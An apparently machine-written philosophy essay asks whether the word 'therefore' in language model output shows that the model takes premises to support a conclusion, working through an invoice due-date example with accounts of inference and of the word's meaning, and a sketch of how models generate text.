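# Whether "therefore" in language model output expresses taking premises to support a conclusion

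## The question, with an invoice as the example

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. Its text often contains argumentative words such as "so", "because" and "therefore". When a person writes "therefore", the word usually marks an inference, which is the act of reaching a conclusion from premises. Many philosophers hold that inferring a conclusion requires taking the premises to support it. It is disputed whether anything in a language model counts as doing this, so it is unclear what a reader may conclude from the "therefore" in a model's answer.

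Here is a constructed example of what a model might produce when a user pastes in an invoice and asks when to pay it:

> The invoice is dated 3 March. Payment is due 30 days after the invoice date. Therefore payment is due on 2 April.

The arithmetic is right, since March has 31 days. The question is what the third sentence shows about whatever produced it. An accounts clerk could write these words, and her "Therefore" would be a fair sign that she saw how the date follows from the terms. A spreadsheet could also print them, with one cell adding 30 to the invoice date and a template putting the result after "Therefore payment is due on". In that case the word is evidence about the person who typed the template but not about the program, which would print "Therefore" even if someone had broken the formula. A language model doesn't fit either case well. Nobody typed the word into a template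 for it, but it learned the word from people who used it as the clerk does.

One answer is that the model does what the clerk does. Something in the model amounts to treating the invoice date and the payment term as support for the due date, and the model gave the due date because of that. *Language and Thought* (2025), a paper on what language models can teach about thinking, leans in this direction. It argues that once we see that models do more than parrot their training text, the conclusion that they can perform inference "needs little argument". Even a model that only repeated stored text would face a hard inference problem in choosing which text to repeat. That may well be right, but it settles less about the invoice than it seems to, because one can accept that a model solves inference problems and still ask whether it takes premises to support a conclusion.

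Another answer is that the model copies the word from human writing. People who set out a date, a term and a result tend to write "therefore" before the result, and a model that has learned from their writing does the same. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes and criticises a more developed sceptical argument by the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang. Stoljar and Zhang hold that a model's beliefs, if it had any, would be about statistical patterns among pieces of English, never about the world. In the invoice example, the model's premise would be something like "the string '2 April' is likely here", which is no reason to believe that anybody owes money on 2 April. A model that reasoned this way would almost always reason badly. Stoljar and Zhang also think that a thinker must mostly reason well, so they conclude that models do not think at all.

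Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference, much as a visual illusion is still a case of seeing, and that someone who infers badly all day is thinking all day. Their own view falls in between. They argue that if models think, their thinking is only associative, with one thought leading to another because of a learned link and not because the first supports the second. On that view, "Therefore" in the invoice text might mark a real transition between thoughts, like a person's move from the thought of thunder to the thought of lightning. Gottlieb and colleagues do not commit themselves to the claim that models think. Other intermediate positions are possible, for instance that a model applies a general rule about dates without anything that deserves to be called an appreciation of the rule.

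### Inference, argument and the Taking Condition

The word "inference" can be confusing here because engineers use it for running a trained model to generate any text, even a limerick. Gottlieb and colleagues note this usage but set it aside, since they want to find out, among other things, whether that process really is inference.

Philosophers distinguish inference from argument. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, describes an argument as a set of propositions, one of them the conclusion and the others premises, and an inference as a psychological transition, such as from one belief to another. The argument about the invoice is good even if nobody has read the invoice, because its premises support its conclusion, meaning that they entail it or at least make it more probable. (Strictly, it also needs a premise about the length of March.) An inference, by contrast,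 is an event that happens in someone at a certain time. A spreadsheet can print a good argument without any inference taking place in it. A clerk who thinks that March has 30 days and arrives at 3 April has made an inference, though a poor one. So a reader who knows only that the model's three sentences are correct can judge the argument but can't tell whether an inference took place.

Gottlob Frege, the German logician who founded modern logic, held that a person infers when she judges something to be true because she is "cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". In *What is inference?* (2012), the philosopher Paul Boghossian starts from this account and loosens it in two ways. People infer from falsehoods as well as truths, so the thinker need only judge the premises to be true. "Cognisant" also suggests that the thinker is right about the justification, which would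 leave no room for bad reasoning, so Boghossian asks instead whether she takes the premises to support the conclusion. The clerk who arrives at 3 April is wrong about what her premises support, but she meets this condition because she takes them to support that date.

The resulting claim, which he calls the Taking Condition, is that to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that. A thinker can meet the first requirement without the second. Suppose the clerk reads the invoice and sees that 2 April follows, but enters that date in the ledger only because the supplier phoned and told her to. She takes the premises to support the conclusion, but she draws it because of the phone call.

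The "because" needs explaining too, since one belief can cause another without any inference. Boghossian borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, the coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped cause the second, but he did not infer the second from the first. Boghossian concedes in a note that his condition does not remove this difficulty, because the taking must also cause the conclusion "in the right way", and he does not claim to have said what the right way is.

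A thinker can reach a correct conclusion from premises without taking them to support it. Philip Pettit describes such a case in a lecture handout, *Minds that speak control their thought by reasoning*. A person believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*. She might then judge "blindly" that *q*, with the answer simply coming to her. Or she might attend to what she believes, ask what follows from it, and arrive at "so, *q*", in which case she has a further belief that links the premises to the conclusion. Pettit also imagines a robot that always judges in the blind way, and does so rationally. On his account, the robot does not reason, however reliable it is.

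In people, the word "so" seems to go with the linking belief. Boghossian likewise observes that a person who infers can always put "so" or "therefore" before her conclusion, and he asks what the words could signify if not that she takes the conclusion to be justified. If that is correct, a "therefore" from a person is ordinarily good evidence of a taking. This may not carry over to a language model, which could have learned to produce the word without the state that goes with it in people. Some philosophers would add that the taking condition is too demanding even for people. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that an account of inference can do without it.

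### How a model comes to print "Therefore"

Only a few facts about the machinery bear on this. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account. A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical weight. It works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one:

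P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A separate procedure uses these probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the calculation runs again on the longer sequence. The text available to the model at any moment is its context window, which in the invoice example includes the user's question, the pasted invoice and the reply so far. A mechanism called attention lets the processing at each position use information from earlier tokens, so "3 March" and "30 days" can both influence the due date the model produces.

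How the procedure picks matters more than one might expect. Slides for a 2026 computer science course at the University of Washington illustrate this with the opening "The city of Paris is". Always choosing the most probable token yields a continuation about the capital of France. Drawing at random from the full range of probabilities can yield "accordion Tuesday gravel". A common compromise draws only from the likeliest tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.9. A setting called temperature also sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw:

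P_T(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

Here s(w) is the network's score for token w, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A low T concentrates nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token.

Suppose that after the second sentence of the invoice text, the probabilities for the next word are 0.6 for "Therefore", 0.25 for "So" and 0.1 for "Payment" (the figures are invented). If the word is drawn at random according to these probabilities, one run may print "Therefore", another may print "So", and occasionally a run will state the due date with no connecting word, even though the network performed the same calculation up to that point each time. Whether "Therefore" appears in a given output thus depends partly on chance, and an investigator would learn more from how its probability changes when the premises change than from whether it appeared once.

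The model produces "Therefore" before it produces "2 April". A clerk has usually reached her conclusion by the time she writes the word, although people sometimes write "therefore" and then stop to work out the rest. The model's procedure leaves open whether the date is already determined inside the network when "Therefore" appears. Once the word is in the context window, it is one of the influences on the date.

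The weights come from training. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. The model learns at this stage where people tend to write "therefore". Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of prompts with good responses. Usually they go on to reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward may reflect how people rank the model's responses. If those people like answers that sound well argued, this stage could make "therefore" more likely whether or not the response contains a good argument.

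Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model only predicts tokens, so its "therefore" cannot be anything more than a prediction. The argument overlooks the later stages of training, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. One way to become good at predicting the date after "Therefore payment is due on", over thousands of different invoices, is to add the number of days to the invoice date. A network trained to predict might learn to do that. It might also learn to rely on a patchwork of remembered cases, or on the rule of thumb that thirty days after a date in early March is a date in early April. The training objective is compatible with all of these.

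Many recent models are trained further, often by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, to write reasoning text before they answer. This text, also called chain of thought, consists of intermediate steps, and for a harder invoice with a discount and a public holiday it might run to several paragraphs. "Therefore" and similar words are common in it and may help the models reach correct answers. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, looked for the moments when such models' internal states carry the most information about the correct answer to a mathematics problem. These moments made up no more than 5% of the steps and tended to coincide with words like "So", "Wait" and "Therefore". Preventing the models from producing such words lowered their scores markedly, whereas suppressing the same number of tokens at random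 made little difference.

By contrast, *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined 6,023 responses, which averaged 106 such words each, and concluded that the words are not necessary for effective reasoning and that reasoning often becomes more efficient without them. "Wait" made up 37% of the words counted, so the result probably has more to do with hesitation than with "therefore". In any case, scores don't show whether a word that raises them does so by expressing a grasp of how premises support a conclusion or only by steering the text toward continuations where correct answers are more common.

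To judge the "Therefore" in the invoice text, we first need to know what a writer commits herself to by putting the word between two sentences. Otherwise it is unclear what the model would be expressing or imitating. The next questions are what state or act could count as taking premises to support a conclusion, and whether Smithies is right that inference does not need it. Then we can ask when a word expresses a state of whoever or whatever produces it, as the clerk's "Therefore" does and the spreadsheet's does not. Experiments become useful only after that, and each half of the Taking Condition needs its own. To test for the taking, one can change the payment term to 60 days, leave 2 April as the stated due date, and see whether "Therefore" becomes less likely in front of that date. To test for the "because", one has to find out whether the model's date came from the premises or from somewhere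 else. The question of association comes last because a model might do well on both tests and still be following learned associations.

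## What the word "therefore" commits its user to

If the last sentence of the invoice text began with "Also" instead of "Therefore", a reader would still learn the correct invoice date, payment term and due date, but she would miss the idea that the due date follows from the other two facts. Philosophers and linguists agree that "therefore" conveys this idea but disagree about how. The disagreement matters when a writer uses "therefore" and the conclusion does not follow. She may have stated a falsehood, or she may have stated only truths and misled her reader about how they are related.

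### Three accounts of the word

Most later writers start from *Logic and conversation* (Grice, 1975), in which the philosopher Paul Grice considers the remark "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." In his view, the speaker has said that the man is English and that he is brave. By using "therefore", she has also committed herself to his bravery following from his being English, but Grice does not count this as part of what she has said. If the man is English and brave but the two are unrelated, her remark is still not, strictly speaking, false. Grice called such content a conventional implicature, meaning something a speaker conveys without saying it, through the settled meaning of a word. By contrast, if a professor writes in a reference only that a student's handwriting is impeccable, readers will gather from the circumstances that the student is no good at philosophy, though no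 word in the letter means that.

The linguist Christopher Potts identifies several conditions in Grice's passage in Potts (2005), *A preliminary case for conventional implicatures*. One is that the commitment is the speaker's own and comes simply from her choosing a word with that meaning. She can't immediately take it back, though she could take back a hint in a reference letter. Potts accepts Grice's definition but leaves "therefore" out of his own evidence, preferring asides such as "the former spy" in "Ames, the former spy, is now behind bars".

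Pavese (2017), *On the meaning of ‘therefore’*, argues that the word triggers a presupposition, something a sentence requires to be already accepted. For example, "It is the knave that stole the tarts" presupposes that somebody stole them. Part of her case against Grice rests on sentences that don't sound true even though their parts are true. Suppose Andrea is a red-haired woman, and the red-haired people under discussion include men. On Grice's account, "Andrea has red hair and is, therefore, female" is true but inappropriate. Pavese doesn't hear it as true. Her account fits that judgement because, on a common view, a sentence can't be true unless its presuppositions are. Pavese (2021), *Lewis Carroll’s regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, extends the idea from the word to arguments in general.

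Vaassen and Sandgren (2021) give the third and plainest account in *And Therefore*. They hold that the dependence is part of what the speaker says. Anyone who says "The switch is on, and therefore the lights are on" has said, among other things, that the lights are on because of the switch. If the lights run on a separate circuit, she has said something false.

One way to choose between the accounts is to see what a hearer can deny. Suppose there is no 30-day term, the supplier named 2 April on the phone, and someone writes, "The invoice is dated 3 March. Therefore payment is due on 2 April." Both dates are right. If the reader replies "That is false", she seems to be disputing one of them. To object to the link between them, she would do better to say "Wait a minute, what does the invoice date have to do with it?" Pavese reports this pattern for "therefore" and a different one for "it follows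 that". After "Mark is an Englishman and from that it follows that he is brave", the reply "That is false" is fine and can deny that his bravery follows from his being English. Pavese's later overview, *The Semantics and Pragmatics of Argumentation*, treats the "wait a minute" reply as a sign of presupposition.

Vaassen and Sandgren judge these cases differently, as do several linguists and philosophers they name. They consider "12 is a number, therefore 12 is even" plainly false. They also note that a bare "no" to "Has Akilah stopped going to class?" concedes that Akilah used to go, whereas one can answer "no" to "Fatima is Australian. Is she therefore cheerful?" without conceding that her mood has anything to do with her nationality. A defender of presupposition can reply that this second "no" objects to the choice of word, much as one might say that John didn't *manage* to solve the problems,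 because someone gave him the answers.

Vaassen and Sandgren suggest that careful people disagree here because a denial applies to whatever the conversation is about. If a user has asked when she must pay, "That is false" denies the date, but if she has asked why the deadline is 2 April and not the end of the month, the same reply denies the link between the premises and the date. Readers who see a test sentence without a conversation have to imagine one, and they may imagine different ones. This seems a good explanation, though Vaassen and Sandgren call it tentative and suggest surveys to check it.

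Further evidence comes from putting the sentence inside a larger one:

- Question: "Is the invoice dated 3 March and payment therefore due on 2 April?"
- Conditional: "If the invoice is dated 3 March and payment is therefore due on 2 April, we are late."
- Negation: "It is not the case that the invoice is dated 3 March and payment is therefore due on 2 April."

A speaker who uttered any of these three would not be asserting that the invoice carries that date, but on a natural reading would still accept that the due date follows from the invoice date. Linguists say that such content projects. Ordinary asserted content does not, so a person who says "If snow is black, I need a different coat" has not committed herself to the claim that snow is black. Presuppositions do project, since "It is not the knave that stole the tarts" still implies that someone stole them. Projection therefore seems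 to be a problem for the view that "therefore" contributes to what is said.

Vaassen and Sandgren answer that projection depends on whether a piece of content is at issue, meaning roughly that it helps to answer the question under discussion. Someone who says "Sure, Bill gave up drinking, but is he therefore a better person?" is asking whether he is better for it, not taking that for granted. Similarly, if someone blames the government for high oil prices, another person may reply that maybe the supply fell and prices therefore rose, offering the connection as a possibility. Standard presuppositions can't easily be used this way. Asked whether Carmen had any unhealthy habits, one can't comfortably answer "Maybe she stopped smoking", although the answer conveys the information wanted.

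In her overview, Pavese replies that presuppositions sometimes fail to project too. For example, a person can say that the knave didn't steal the tarts because there is no knave. She thinks the exceptions count against Grice, because conventional implicatures project from almost everywhere, including reports of what other people believe. "George believes that Mary is English and, therefore, brave" need not commit the speaker to any link between being English and being brave. I think she is right about Grice's account, but the evidence so far doesn't decide between her account and that of Vaassen and Sandgren, who claim only that their view is at least as plausible as its rivals. The choice makes a modest difference for the invoice. If 2 April doesn't follow from what comes before it, the text is false on their view and neither true nor false on Pavese's.

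### Pavese's entry and four possible invoices

Pavese gives her proposal a precise form. She models the shared assumptions of a conversation as a set of possible worlds, where a world is a complete way things could be. The set, c, contains every world in which all the shared assumptions hold. Accepting a sentence means discarding the worlds in which it is false. If Γ stands for the premises φ₁ to φₙ, and ⟨φ⟩ for the worlds where φ is true, then accepting the premises gives:

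c + Γ = c ∩ ⟨φ₁⟩ ∩ … ∩ ⟨φₙ⟩

The discourse "Γ; therefore, ψ" has a truth value in a context c only if the shared assumptions in c and the premises Γ together entail the conclusion ψ. This means ψ must be true in every world of c + Γ.

Suppose a user and whoever is answering her know that the invoice is dated either 3 or 10 March, that the term is either 30 or 60 days, and that the supplier counts from the invoice date. That leaves four worlds:

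| World | Invoice date | Term | Payment due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | 30 days | 2 April |
| 2 | 3 March | 60 days | 2 May |
| 3 | 10 March | 30 days | 9 April |
| 4 | 10 March | 60 days | 9 May |

"The invoice is dated 3 March" rules out worlds 3 and 4, and "Payment is due 30 days after the invoice date" rules out world 2. Payment is due on 2 April in the one remaining world, so "Therefore payment is due on 2 April" is defined.

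Without the sentence about the term, worlds 1 and 2 both remain, and in world 2 payment is due on 2 May. "Therefore payment is due on 2 April" is then undefined, even if 2 April is the right date.

The result depends on what the parties already accept. If they had known from the start that the term was 30 days, only worlds 1 and 3 would have been open, and the invoice date alone would have been a sufficient premise. Pavese gives the example "Mark is a progressive and he is, therefore, from the North". This usually sounds absurd, but it is fine among researchers who know that all the progressives in their experiment come from the North. Vaassen and Sandgren point out that their view accommodates this case equally well, because the truth of what people say often varies with context.

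Readers also supply missing premises themselves. Pavese's example is "John is in Pittsburgh. Therefore, John is in Pennsylvania." Someone who didn't know where Pittsburgh is will probably accept this and learn that it is in Pennsylvania. Linguists call this accommodation. Similarly, a user who reads that an invoice is dated 3 March and that payment is *therefore* due on 2 April may infer a 30-day payment term. If a model wrote the sentence, she has relied on "therefore" to infer a premise that the model never stated and may not have used.

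Pavese's entry makes the result undefined when the test for "therefore" fails, so the failure carries over to the negated sentence. In the simplest version of her semantics, negating a sentence removes the worlds that the sentence would have kept. Take the negated sentence from the list above, in a conversation where everyone knows that the term is 30 days, so that worlds 1 and 3 are open. Negation removes world 1, which the sentence would have kept, and the hearer learns from the remaining world 3 that the invoice carries the other date. The link between date and deadline is unaffected, as projection requires. If the term is unknown, the test fails and the negated sentence is undefined too. If a failed test instead returned the empty set, making the sentence simply false, negation would remove nothing, and the negated sentence would be acceptable but uninformative. Pavese thinks "therefore"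 differs from "must" in carrying the failure over to the negation. "It is not the case that John must be in Holland" presupposes nothing about where John is.

For the argument to be sound in c, Pavese also requires that the premises already hold in every world of c. With four worlds open, the invoice argument is defined but unsound, because the parties have settled neither the date nor the term. Once they accept both, the same argument is sound. Soundness here depends on what the parties accept, so the argument is still sound in their conversation if everybody has misread a 10 as a 3.

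People also write "therefore" where the premises only make the conclusion likely, so entailment may look too strict. Pavese and the philosopher Alexander Kocurek, whose extended account is discussed below, report disagreement about "Mark owns a Bentley. Therefore, he is rich." They suggest that such arguments rest on unstated assumptions, for instance that the future will resemble the past. They also suggest that the conclusion often carries a qualification, stated or implied. "Suppliers usually allow 30 days. Therefore payment is probably due on 2 April" can meet the entailment requirement if the model of the conversation includes probabilities, but it should fail without "probably".

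### Suppositions and arguments within arguments

The invoice text is a simple argument, with two asserted premises and a conclusion. Reasoning text is rarely that simple. It often includes separate cases, assumptions made for the sake of argument, and asides. A single set of worlds can't keep track of these, because supposing something is not accepting it. Kocurek and Pavese, in *The Dynamics of Argumentative Discourse*, replace the single set with a tree of sets. The root represents what the parties accept outright. Each supposition starts a new branch, which is a copy of the set it grew from minus the worlds where the supposition is false. A supposition within a supposition starts a further branch from that one.

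For any set s in the tree, their test for a conclusion φ is short:

s[∴φ] = s if s[φ] = s, and undefined otherwise

Here s[φ] is what remains of s after accepting φ. If accepting the conclusion removes nothing from s, then s already supported it. On this account, someone who writes "therefore" adds no information but draws attention to something already settled.

Consider a constructed piece of reasoning text about an invoice whose terms are hard to read:

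> Suppose the term is 30 days. (The invoice is dated 3 March.) Then payment is due on 2 April. Suppose instead the term is 60 days. Then payment is due on 2 May. Therefore payment is not due in March.

At the root, all four worlds are open. Supposing a 30-day term creates a branch with worlds 1 and 3. The remark in brackets is not part of the supposition, so it removes worlds 3 and 4 from the root. Kocurek and Pavese let such information spread upwards into the branches, so only world 1 remains in the branch, and "Then payment is due on 2 April" passes there. Supposing a 60-day term copies the root, which now contains worlds 1 and 2, and keeps only world 2, where payment is due on 2 May. The final "Therefore" goes back to the root, and its conclusion passes because payment falls after March in both worlds. "Therefore payment is due on 2 April" would have been undefined there, although nearly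 the same words passed three sentences earlier.

To check a "therefore", a reader first has to work out which premises it refers back to. Kocurek and Pavese liken the word to a pronoun, because it needs something earlier in the text to refer to. A person can glance at the clock and say "We must leave!", but "Therefore, we should leave" is odd as an opening remark. What the word refers to can be ambiguous. In their example, a speaker considers the case where it rains, then the case where it doesn't, and concludes that one should *therefore* take an umbrella. The conclusion may rest on both cases together or only on the supposition that it doesn't rain.

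Kocurek and Pavese also discuss a ban on returning to an earlier case once a later one has begun. If the ban is right, a model that tries 30 days, switches to 60, and then draws a conclusion that holds only for 30 has written a "therefore" with nothing acceptable to attach to, even though the conclusion may be correct for 30 days. A model can also drop steps in a long reasoning text without saying so, and the formal account has no rule for determining which suppositions are still in force. They assume that those relations are already settled in a text.

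English uses different words to mark some of this structure. "Suppose it is raining. Then the streets are wet" is natural, but most people find it slightly odd with "therefore" in place of "then". In 2017 Pavese concluded that "therefore" requires premises that the speaker has asserted. She withdrew the general claim in a later overview, because "If it were raining, the streets would, therefore, be wet" is acceptable. "So" is more flexible than either word and can open a conversation ("So, you have arrived!"). Kocurek and Pavese use one symbol for all these words and leave the differences for later work.

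### Reporting a dependence without inferring

Someone standing in the office under the lights might say, "The switch is on, and therefore the lights are on." She can see that the lights are on without inferring it, and she is explaining why they are. Pavese's overview has a similar case in "John pushed Max. Therefore, Max fell", told as part of yesterday's events to someone who may already know about the fall. An explanation usually takes for granted the thing it explains, whereas an argument that takes its conclusion for granted begs the question.

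Pavese shows that a causal "therefore" can be used to argue and a logical one to explain. A prosecutor may tell a jury that a man was ruthless, was short of money and knew about his wife's savings, and that he therefore killed her. The connection is causal, but the prosecutor is arguing for a conclusion that the jury does not yet accept. Conversely, someone can deduce from a general law about knees, tables and inkwells, plus the fact that a knee struck this table, that the inkwell tipped over. The purpose of the deduction is to explain a spill that everyone can see.

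The possible-worlds test doesn't separate the two uses either. Kocurek and Pavese handle a causal "therefore" by adding causal laws to the assumptions and then checking, as before, whether the premises support the conclusion. Pavese attributes the difference between arguing and explaining to what she calls utterance force, the total effect of saying something on a particular occasion. It can vary with the mental states of the speaker and audience while the core meaning of "therefore" stays the same.

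"Therefore" in the invoice text could express an inference or an explanation. If the pasted invoice has "Due: 2 April" printed at the foot, a model could copy the date from there and produce the same three sentences. They would be true even by Vaassen and Sandgren's standard, since the due date does depend on the invoice date and the term. But "Therefore" would explain a date that the model already had. Anyone who wants to use the word as evidence of an inference has to check first whether the conclusion was already in the context window. Removing the printed date and asking again would be a start.

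### What the word leaves open about its user

Whether the dependence is implicated, presupposed or said, it ordinarily holds between the things the sentences are about. The invoice date and the term determine the due date whether or not anyone is thinking about them. Vaassen and Sandgren allow an exception for "We saw smoke, therefore there is a fire", where our belief that there is a fire depends on our seeing smoke, but the fire itself doesn't. They hold that such readings are generally available, so even the sentence about the switch can mean that the speaker believes what she does about the lights because of what she believes about the switch.

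That reading comes close to the second half of the Taking Condition, that the thinker draws the conclusion because she takes the premises to support it. But it doesn't make the word a reliable sign of taking. One belief can be due to another without any inference, as in the example of the man with the coffee stain. A speaker can also say that one of her beliefs rests on another when it doesn't, because she is dishonest or mistaken about herself.

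On the more usual reading, the gap is easiest to see with arithmetic. Take:

> 7 is odd. Therefore 91 is not prime.

91 is 7 × 13 in every possible world, so any shared assumptions entail that 91 is not prime, with or without the premise. "7 is odd; therefore 91 is not prime" is therefore defined, and since 7 is also odd in every world, it is sound. But the writer need not have noticed that 91 is divisible by 7. They might have believed that odd numbers are never prime, or chosen both numbers at random.

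Pavese recognizes the general difficulty, and her overview mentions an argument from "Paris is in France" to the conclusion that it either is or isn't raining in Ecuador, which also passes but sounds wrong. The problem extends to an example she used against Grice in 2017, "13 is a number and is, therefore, odd". Since 13 is odd in every world, the sentence satisfies her own entry, although she does not hear it as true. She suggests that the strangeness may be due to conversational irrelevance. Alternatively, "therefore" may require a stricter kind of support, in which the premises must bear on the conclusion, as in relevance logic. Vaassen and Sandgren seem to handle such cases better, since 91 being composite presumably doesn't depend on 7 being odd.

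A stricter support relation would rule out the bad example, but people could still use "therefore" without following the inference. "7 divides 91. Therefore 91 is not prime" should satisfy any reasonable standard of support, and a person can copy it out of a textbook without understanding it. A possible-worlds model also leaves out the work of inference. On this model, a user who has read "3 March" and "30 days" but hasn't counted the days already has information that settles the date as 2 April, because the count comes out the same in every possible world. Yet counting the days may be her whole task. Kocurek and Pavese themselves say that their semantics tests whether the premises support the conclusion in the context, not whether the inference is justified.

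In one respect, "therefore" does concern its user's state of mind, because the speaker presents herself as accepting that the conclusion follows. Pavese observes that it sounds self-defeating to say "Jill is English. Therefore, she is brave" and then add that one doesn't believe her bravery follows. *Carroll's Regress Times Three* similarly describes an arguer as committed to the premises supporting the conclusion, without claiming that they do. Kocurek and Pavese compare "therefore" with "I hereby conclude", where saying the phrase is itself the act of concluding, but they find differences. "Mary believes that Paolo is from Turin and, therefore, Italian" can report Mary's own reasoning, while "I conclude" in the same position can't.

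A person can take on a commitment without any corresponding state of mind. A student who copies a proof from the board, including its "therefore", can fairly be asked why the last line follows, even if she has no idea.

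## What it is to take premises to support a conclusion

In Boghossian's terms, whoever wrote a proof took the premises to support the conclusion, and the student who copies the proof without following it does not. Philosophers disagree about what this taking is. Some identify it with a belief or an intuition, some with following a rule, and some with a feeling that accompanies a step in thought. The choice matters for the invoice text because some of these would be much easier to find in a language model than others.

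### Why inference seems to need taking

In Boghossian's example, a person wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, combines this with her knowledge that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet. The step takes little effort, but she is conscious of it, and it is something she does. Boghossian sets aside automatic processing that she is unaware of, such as whatever lets her see that one object is farther away than another.

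Boghossian argues that one thought can directly cause another without any inference. In the coffee stain example, one belief causes another only by way of a dropped cup, but his example of the habitual depressive has no such intermediate step. Whenever this man thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes on to think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world." The first thought directly causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. Boghossian's explanation is that he doesn't take the first to support the second. A person who infers is trying to work out what her beliefs support, whereas the depressive's gloomy thought just comes to him.

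Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, points out that the content of the first thought matters here, since the thought of fun brings on the thought of suffering. So showing that a model prints "2 April" because of what "3 March" and "30 days" mean would not be enough to show that it takes them to support that answer. Shea also discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which someone understands every line of a mathematical proof but at one point fails to see why the next line follows. If her teachers had drilled her to make that step anyway, she would get it right every time and still have no sense that the line follows. Training could conceivably do the same to a model.

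Boghossian also thinks that taking explains the difference between meaning to reason deductively and meaning to reason inductively. The premises of a deductive argument guarantee its conclusion, while those of an inductive argument only make it likely. Anyone can assess an argument by either standard, but a mathematician should worry if her premises don't guarantee her conclusion, while a scientist need not. The difference seems to lie in how each took her premises to support her conclusion. Similarly, a clerk might conclude that payment is due on 2 April because this supplier nearly always allows 30 days, or because the invoice states a 30-day term. If a model's "Therefore" expresses a taking, there should be some fact about which kind of support the model takes its premises to give.

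Boghossian's remaining example is someone who claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem in one step from the Peano axioms, a few basic principles about whole numbers, without knowing any proof. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles proved it with a very long argument. The step would not lead from truth to falsehood, because the theorem is true, but it seems to be no inference at all rather than a poor one. Boghossian thinks this is because an ordinary person can't take the axioms to support the theorem except by way of a proof. (He makes an exception for people like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found many more facts about numbers obvious.) A model could easily print the axioms followed by "Therefore" and the theorem, having learned from its training text that the theorem is true. On Boghossian's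 view, this would not be an inference from the axioms.

Pavese's *Reasoning and Presuppositions* (2021) gives another reason to accept the Taking Condition. People can criticise a piece of reasoning because the premises do not support the conclusion, or because the reasoner had no good grounds for drawing it. A clerk who arrives at 2 April by a muddled count that happens to come out right is open only to the second criticism. Neither criticism makes much sense when applied to the depressive. Pavese explains this by saying that a reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion, and can be right or wrong, justified or unjustified, in doing so. She objects to several accounts of taking because they lose this explanation. The difference can't just be that reasoning is an action and the depressive's gloomy thought is not, since saying "hi" to a passer-by is also an action, and nobody asks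 whether the evidence justifies it.

*Inferring by Attaching Force* (Hlobil 2019) argues that inferring puts a thinker in a state that commits her to the goodness of her inference. Suppose a clerk infers from the date and the term that payment is due on 2 April, while believing that they don't support this conclusion or suspending judgement on whether they do. She is irrational, and if she is conscious of both the inference and the doubt, she will feel the tension between them. Hlobil thinks she is irrational because she violates this commitment. Other philosophers explain her irrationality differently and think that inference needs no taking at all. But if Hlobil is right, any account of taking has to explain where the commitment comes from.

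### Beliefs about the step

If taking is a state of mind, the obvious candidate is a belief. On the most demanding version, it is a belief about one's own judgements. The clerk would have to believe that her judgements about the invoice date and the term support her judgement that payment is due on 2 April. Boghossian objects that her reason for settling on 2 April is the terms of the invoice, not a fact about her own mind. He also thinks the belief is too sophisticated for many thinkers who plainly reason. In his example, two children, Luke and Drew, are playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke may have no concept of a premise or a conclusion, let alone of one belief justifying another.

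By this standard, a model would have to represent its own judgements and represent some of them as justifying others. Phrases such as "I have established that" are weak evidence that a model does this, because people often write them and a model can learn where to use them.

Neta (2013), in *What is an inference*, holds a view of this kind in which "therefore" is central. As Hlobil reports the view, to infer Q from P is simply to judge "P and therefore Q". This judgement is roughly that P and Q are both true and that one's belief that P doxastically justifies one's belief that Q, meaning that one is justified in holding the second belief because it rests on the first. Neta's "therefore" thus concerns the thinker's own beliefs, whereas on the more usual reading the word in the invoice text concerns the date and the term themselves. On Neta's view, the judgement is the inference, rather than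 a sign that an inference has taken place somewhere else. A model that made this judgement would have inferred, but it could print "therefore" without making the judgement.

Pettit avoids the objection about the clerk's reason by treating her belief as a belief about propositions. She believes that "payment is due on 2 April" follows from the two statements before it, and this belief guides her to her conclusion. In the passage that Boghossian quotes, Pettit uses this idea to explain why he thinks his robot can't reason. The robot forms beliefs, but it has no attitudes towards propositions as such. It can't ask itself whether one proposition is consistent with another, and then pay attention to how they are related because it wants to get its belief right.

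A language model has one advantage over the robot, since it can print the question "Does 2 April follow?" and an answer to it. Both stay in the context window, where they can influence what the model prints next. This would meet Pettit's standard only if the answer guided the model's conclusion and the model had something like a desire to get it right. A model that printed "Yes, this follows" after both good and bad steps would not meet it.

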